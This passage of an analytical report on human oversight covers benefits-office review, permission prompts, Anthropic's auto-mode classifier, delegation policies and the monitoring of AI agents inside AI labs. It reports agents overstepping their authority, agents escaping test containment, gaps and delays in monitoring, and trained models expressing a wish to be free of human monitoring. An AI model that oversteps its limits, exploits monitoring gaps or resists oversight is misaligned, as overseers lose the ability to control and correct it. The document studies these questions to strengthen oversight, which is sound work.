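A purchaser can use the classification to ask a supplier which of the three designs it is buying. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to apply from the outside, since software can ask an official twenty questions and ignore her answers. They also propose that the designs that involve people most have the greatest potential for safety. This is an argument about what a person could contribute, and they did not test whether people given more influence use it well.

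### Proving that a review was real

The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to show that it complies. Dutch civil procedure normally places the burden of proof on whoever relies on a fact, and lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2023) raise the question of whether the Uber ruling partly reversed that burden. There is a good case for reversing it, because a driver in London cannot prove what an employee did in Kraków, and leaving the burden on drivers would favour companies that kept no records.

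Under British guidance, the ICO may likewise treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The regulator has also suggested a form of seeded-error test, which it compares to mystery shopping.

In the Dutch cases, an undisputed interview was enough, but a description of internal protocols and a team in another country was not. These cases are a small basis for general advice, and the appeal judges did not say that an interview is always necessary. Interviews can also take a lot of time. If the benefits office planned to refuse 300 people a month and spoke to each for 20 minutes, the calls would take 100 hours a month, more than 60% of one official's working time.

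An office might more easily assemble a file with the official's training record, the documents she opened, her notes of any telephone calls, and examples of recommendations she changed, with her reasons. Results from seeded-error tests would be better evidence of whether the review works. No court in these cases had such results, so an office can't be sure how much weight a court would give them. They could also hurt the office, because if officials catch only 40% of the errors in a test, a claimant could use that as evidence that the review failed her. An office may therefore prefer not to run the test, which is an argument for regulators to require it.

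### Green's case against relying on oversight

All these rules assume that a person with enough knowledge and authority can do what the law requires. Ben Green challenged that assumption in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and argued from the evidence that people cannot reliably perform the tasks that many of these policies assign them.

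He also argued that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. A government criticized for using a biased model can answer that an official always has the final say. The model then stays in use, and attention moves from the people who chose it to the official who failed to correct it.

Green proposed that an agency should have to justify a system before adopting it. The agency would explain why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and give evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval. The benefits office could test its officials on old claims with known answers. If their review raised the number of wrong decisions, as in the earlier seeded-error example, the office could not present it as a safeguard against error.

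The AI Act takes a small step in this direction by requiring public bodies to make an assessment before they first use an AI system. But the assessment has to describe the human oversight, which is much easier than producing evidence that the oversight works.

People do sometimes catch errors, as the Allegheny hotline workers did, and this counts against Green's pessimism. But their working conditions seem to have helped, so their success supports his demand for evidence about each arrangement at least as strongly.

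Rebecca Crootof and colleagues (2023), whom Crick cites, list several roles for a person besides correcting errors, including justifying a decision, taking responsibility for it and slowing a process down. An official who rarely improves the model's accuracy may still give a claimant someone to speak to, so it is fair to object to judging every reviewer by the share of errors she catches. But lawmakers who require a person for one of these other reasons should state that reason in the law, because an office shouldn't present a sympathetic listener as a check on errors.

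Prior approval could also become a formality. Elected councillors may understand the model less well than the officials do, and a supplier can change it after the councillors have voted. Approval would need an expiry date, and the model would need new tests after each update, at some expense to a small office.

Green argues persuasively that nobody should rely on human oversight without evidence that it works. His claim that oversight rules help bad systems survive is plausible but harder to establish, because nobody can observe which systems governments would have dropped without those rules. Removing the official without putting anything in the official's place could leave claimants worse off, but Green's proposal doesn't require this, since an agency could keep its reviewers once it had shown what they contribute.

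### The moral crumple zone

A rule that puts a reviewer in charge only on paper can also harm her. In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company behind it. The Patriot director who faced a recommended reprimand after the F/A-18 shootdown was in a similar position.

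The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, shows why such cases are hard to judge. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed her as she walked her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over if necessary, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when automation usually works. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

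The operator could have watched the road, so she was not simply a scapegoat. Defenders of individual responsibility can add that operators who expect no consequences may pay even less attention. But the company had designed a job that requires a person to stay alert for hours while almost nothing happens, and psychologists have known for decades that people do this badly. One can hold her responsible for looking away and still think the company deserved more blame than it received.

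Chiodo and colleagues sort the failures of human oversight into five groups: the machine, the workflow, the interface between person and machine, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. Most of these are beyond a reviewer's control. If the benefits official misses a hospital letter because the summary left it out, the machine failed first. If she had no time to open the original, the workflow failed too.

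Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) held that effective oversight requires a person who understands the system, can act on her own judgement, has the power to intervene, and intends to do the job properly. A contract based on these conditions could hold an official responsible for a wrong decision only if her office had given her the training, time and access to correct it. Otherwise, the manager who set her caseload would be responsible.

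Chiodo and colleagues see an unavoidable trade-off in having a person contribute at many points, which makes each step of the process easier to explain but responsibility for the result harder to assign. Suppose the official accepts a medical letter, the software then miscalculates an income, and she later approves an award based on both. The log records each step, but she and the developer can each blame the other for the mistake. The office can avoid some of these arguments by writing down beforehand who answers for each step, including the calculations the official has no practical way to check.

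## Authority over AI agents that act faster than people can review

Writing down who answers for each step is manageable when a claim involves only a few steps, but an AI agent can take dozens. Suppose the benefits office replaces its model with an agent that takes 40 actions on each of the 1,000 monthly claims, such as fetching a tax record, writing to a landlord or updating a payment. An official who did nothing but approve these 40,000 actions would have about 14 seconds for each.

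She would also see each action out of context. Requesting a claimant's bank statement, copying it into a file and sending the file to an outside address may each look routine, but together they leak the claimant's private data.

### What happens to permission prompts

Anthropic designed Claude Code to ask programmers for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

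Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. A plan covers many actions and describes them in ordinary language, which probably makes it easier to judge. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance.

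Some users turn off permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with them disabled. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes another Anthropic study, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. They may have been saving their attention for the moments that needed it.

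To find out whether people catch a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was obvious. The drop over the session fits what happens in other jobs where people seldom find anything wrong.

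### The case for automated review

Anthropic's remedy is "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier decides whether risky actions may go ahead. It blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved and allowed 6 that a tester had refused, and it did no worse late in a session. The company also reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though people who choose it may differ from those who don't.

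Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

An earlier test used 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what its user authorised. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

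The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to approve a bad action. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the results of its commands made the classifier worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's instructions. Human evaluators also agree with an AI more often when they see its reasons, so an office could try showing human reviewers only the user's messages and the agent's commands.

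The evidence supports the claim that a classifier catches more than people who click through prompts, but it doesn't compare the classifier with someone who checks carefully. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for careful reviewers, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Anthropic sells the product and ran or commissioned the tests, although an outside group, Apollo Research, supplied some of the attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

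The results may not carry over to a benefits office, because a wrongful refusal is harder to recognise than a command that deletes a database: it looks like any other refusal. A classifier could stop the agent from changing a claimant's bank details more reliably than it could determine whether the claimant is entitled to benefits.

### Approving rules instead of actions

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give the example of a research leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. If she approves every reply, she loses most of the benefit of having the agent. If she looks only at overall patterns, she may learn of a problem after the harm is done. They propose that she set the rules, values and conditions for handing work back before the agent starts, then inspect the results and revise them.

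A human assistant would gradually learn that unpublished results are confidential, and could ask when unsure. The researchers argue that people can't count on an agent to learn this way, so the research leader has to write down expectations that colleagues would normally pick up on the job.

They also hold that whoever sets the rules must answer for what the agent does, even without being at fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions. In the benefits office, the manager who set the agent's limits would be responsible, not whichever official was on duty. The argument is philosophical and is most convincing when the manager could have foreseen the problem.

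The office's rules might let the agent read files, request missing documents and calculate awards. The agent would need an official's consent to refuse, reduce or stop a payment, and could never change bank details, delete records or alter its own permissions.

Spending limits have to cover totals as well as single actions. A limit of £50 per payment still lets an agent spend £50,000 across 1,000 claims, so the office might add a limit of £2,000 a day. It could also make the agent's authority expire each evening unless someone renews it, so that an agent everyone has forgotten about will stop.

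Staged execution gives people a chance to undo the work. For example, the agent could prepare 200 letters, and the software could hold them until an official has checked 20 at random. If 20 of the 200 contain the same mistake, the sample has an 89% chance of including at least one of them, although the official still has to notice it. If only one letter is wrong, the chance is 10%. Sampling therefore suits repeated software faults better than rare errors, and a letter that would cause someone to lose their home needs its own check.

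Claude Code's rules already use reversibility in this way. In auto mode, the agent can edit project files without a check because programmers can restore earlier versions. The classifier checks most commands and any changes outside the project. Its default rules cover irreversible deletion, sending data outside, weakening security and bypassing review.

### Three proposals for setting the limits

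*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes an Agentic Delegation Policy, a document that sorts actions into autonomous, advisory and prohibited tiers. Its main example is a group of agents that prepares patients to leave hospital. The agents may read a chart and compare medication lists on their own. They may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician must approve the draft. The agents may never sign a discharge order, send instructions to the patient or change a standing medication order.

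The policy also requires the agents to stop in certain cases, for instance if missing chart data remain unresolved for two hours. They must pass a conflict to a clinician after a set number of failed attempts to resolve it. They delete their working notes when the episode of care ends. Any new version of the model must pass tests of the tier boundaries before the hospital uses it.

The hospital first has to justify using agents at all. It would set a target in advance, such as cutting discharge delays by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. Arora and colleagues reject using an agent in a second example, checking code against style rules, because a simpler program would do.

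Stop conditions are probably the most useful part of the policy, because an agent that keeps trying can do more damage than one that stops. The clinician's approval is the weak point. An agent that overlooks a medicine has no discrepancy to report, and a busy clinician may sign the draft for the same reasons a benefits official does.

#### Confidence that rises with severity

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, use the term "delegation envelope" for the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action falls inside the envelope if it fits the task, rests on admissible evidence, uses a permitted method and has the right authority behind it. Since the agent may be unsure about any of these, it acts alone only if

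P(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(*R*),

where *R* is the severity of the action and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. The combined requirement is stricter than it may look. If each condition holds with 97% probability, independently of the others, all four hold only 89% of the time.

In one example, an agent has to rebook an employee's trip because a meeting has moved. The agent may hold a seat on a domestic flight in the same cabin if the extra fare is below a cap. It asks when the extra fare is close to the cap, and needs approval for any international trip.

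The formula doesn't specify the threshold. The benefits office could set it as it did for reviews, by weighing the cost of asking against the loss from a mistake. If each question costs £5, the threshold is 90% when a mistake would cost £50 and 99.9% when it would cost £5,000.

Few offices could check an agent's stated confidence of 99.9%. They would need about 3,000 comparable actions without a mistake to be reasonably sure that the error rate was below one in a thousand. For the most serious actions, an office would do better to require consent however confident the agent says it is.

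Armesto and Kolb also point out that permitted steps can add up to a forbidden sequence. An organisation may let someone draft payments and approve payments, but not approve a payment they drafted themselves. Software that checks each action separately would miss the violation.

#### Delegation between agents

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, also considers agents that pass work to other agents. It treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as a division of labour. People can hand over a task more freely if its result is easy to check and its effects are easy to reverse. An agent can therefore have looser limits on drafting an email than on sending one.

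A manager's "span of control" is the number of workers they can supervise effectively, and the idea has been applied to AI agents. An organisation has to find out how many agents a person can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors, and the answer will depend on the task.

If each agent in a long chain carries out any request that isn't plainly forbidden, a small misunderstanding at the start can grow as work passes from one agent to the next. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question an ambiguous request or ask a person to confirm it, even when no rule forbids the request.

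They also want the amount of oversight to change with circumstances, while Arora and colleagues fix tiers in advance. Flexible oversight suits unpredictable work, but an official may not know on a given day what the agent is allowed to do. The naval working agreements dealt with this by letting automation vary only within limits the crew had set beforehand.

| Scheme | What people settle in advance | When a person decides | Evidence |
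|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Three tiers of action, stop conditions, memory and tests after updates | Advisory actions and unresolved conflicts | Worked examples and advice from two practitioners, with trials still to come |
| Armesto and Kolb | Task, evidence, method and authority | At or beyond the limits, or when confidence is too low for the severity | A conceptual framework with proposed benchmarks |
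| Tomašev and colleagues | Roles, boundaries and accountability | Ambiguous requests, and other points that depend on the task | A proposed framework |
| Anthropic's auto mode | Allowed actions, blocked categories and exceptions | After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, or when the agent asks | In use, with tests that the company ran or commissioned |

### AI companies' own research

AI companies face the problem on the largest scale because they use agents to develop new models. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. In a November 2026 Apollo Research report, Pistillo and colleagues write that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that agents did most of a task from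 a broad request while people supervised and approved the results.

The report estimates that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches human safety reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues inferred from OpenAI's account of its monitoring that 0.001% to 0.01% of the company's internal coding runs reached a person.

Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million. That total covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. People review about 50 transcripts a week, or between one in two million and one in a million. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gives the count of 50, as does ai.rud.is (2026) in its account of that report.

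These percentages leave out ordinary supervision. An engineer who reads her agent's code before using it doesn't count as a safety reviewer, so the figures don't mean that people look at only one piece of work in a million.

Reviewing a small share of transcripts can be enough if the monitors pick the right ones, but the filters pass on only about one in 2,000 of those flagged. If 100 of a week's flags were serious, at least 50 would go unread at the usual rate, however good the filters were. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps, and they know of no published test of the people who review flagged transcripts.

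An agent can take many actions after a monitor flags it. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run didn't end until two and a half hours after that. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 900 actions in that time. A sudden rise in flags would lengthen the delay. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear, although a company could presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

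Companies have a strong incentive to remove human checks. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. If nothing else changed, removing the wait would make those sessions five times as fast, so a company that kept it might fall behind competitors that removed it.

#### Decisions that companies could reserve

Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies state which decisions they will never delegate to agents. Their examples include:

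- starting a costly training run or scaling up experiments
- deploying a model, inside the company or outside it
- weakening the oversight of agents
- choosing which version of a model to develop further
- pausing or continuing work on safety grounds
- retiring or replacing a model

People still make the most consequential of these decisions, but the companies haven't made clear which ones people will continue to make. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" without naming them. Decisions to weaken oversight probably need human approval most, because an agent that could authorise them could remove the other limits too.

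A decision reserved for people can still become a formality. Analysts in the trial described earlier chose their agent's preferred option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose a seeded-error test for these decisions, which would measure how often people override deliberately flawed proposals. Nobody has published results from such a test.

The measure would be harder to use here than in a benefits office. Companies make too few decisions of this size to give a precise result, and staff would probably notice a fictitious proposal for a large training run.

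### Whether the system keeps to the terms

Limits are of little use if the agent ignores them. Developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, and some provisions resemble terms in a decision contract. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to undermine legitimate human oversight and to put this ahead of its wider ethical judgement. Claude may object to an instruction or decline to help, but may not resist correction through deception or sabotage.

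OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in autumn 2025, calls for an agreed "scope of autonomy" before an agent acts. The scope covers the goals the agent may pursue, the side effects and costs it may cause, and the point at which it must stop unless someone renews its authority. These limits are close to those Arora and colleagues propose.

Both documents also say that models should express uncertainty, and Anthropic's says that Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Neither provision can replace the contract's own terms. A claimant whose file a model summarised never talks to the model, so they have no chance to ask. Telling a model to express uncertainty doesn't make the percentages it states accurate.

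Such documents describe the developer's aims, which training may not achieve. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, trained open models on different sets of principles to compare the results. One set described a virtuous agent with autonomy and a sense of its own worth. Another described an agent subordinate to human authority, and a third contained general "helpful and harmless" rules.

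As models received more training on the virtuous principles, they increasingly endorsed or showed behaviour that the researchers considered dangerous in a very powerful AI, such as expressing a desire for freedom from constant human monitoring. The subordinate models showed the least of this behaviour but were the easiest to misuse for purposes such as misinformation or illegal acts. A model that always defers will also defer to a person with bad intentions, so a contract has to specify whose instructions the model should follow.

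The experiment is weak evidence of how a particular commercial model will behave. The researchers trained the models themselves, and their measure of risk includes traits such as a willingness to stand one's ground, which can be useful when an instruction is wrong. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should also be virtuous, but human oversight takes priority.

In actual use, agents have exceeded their authority without any sign of hostility. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job". The agent tried to delete the job with the closest name, although that job might have belonged to someone else. In another case reported by Anthropic, an agent that was asked to set up read-only access to billing data tried to use a role with full administrative control, and a classifier stopped it. These are selected examples, so they can't show how often agents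 exceed their authority.

In more serious cases during testing, agents with strong hacking skills got past restrictions meant to contain them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one response, an automatic check that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

The benefits office can apply the same principle more simply. If an official tells the agent to "sort out" a claim, the agent may conclude that it should change the claimant's bank details, but it can't if the office has never given it access to the system that stores them.
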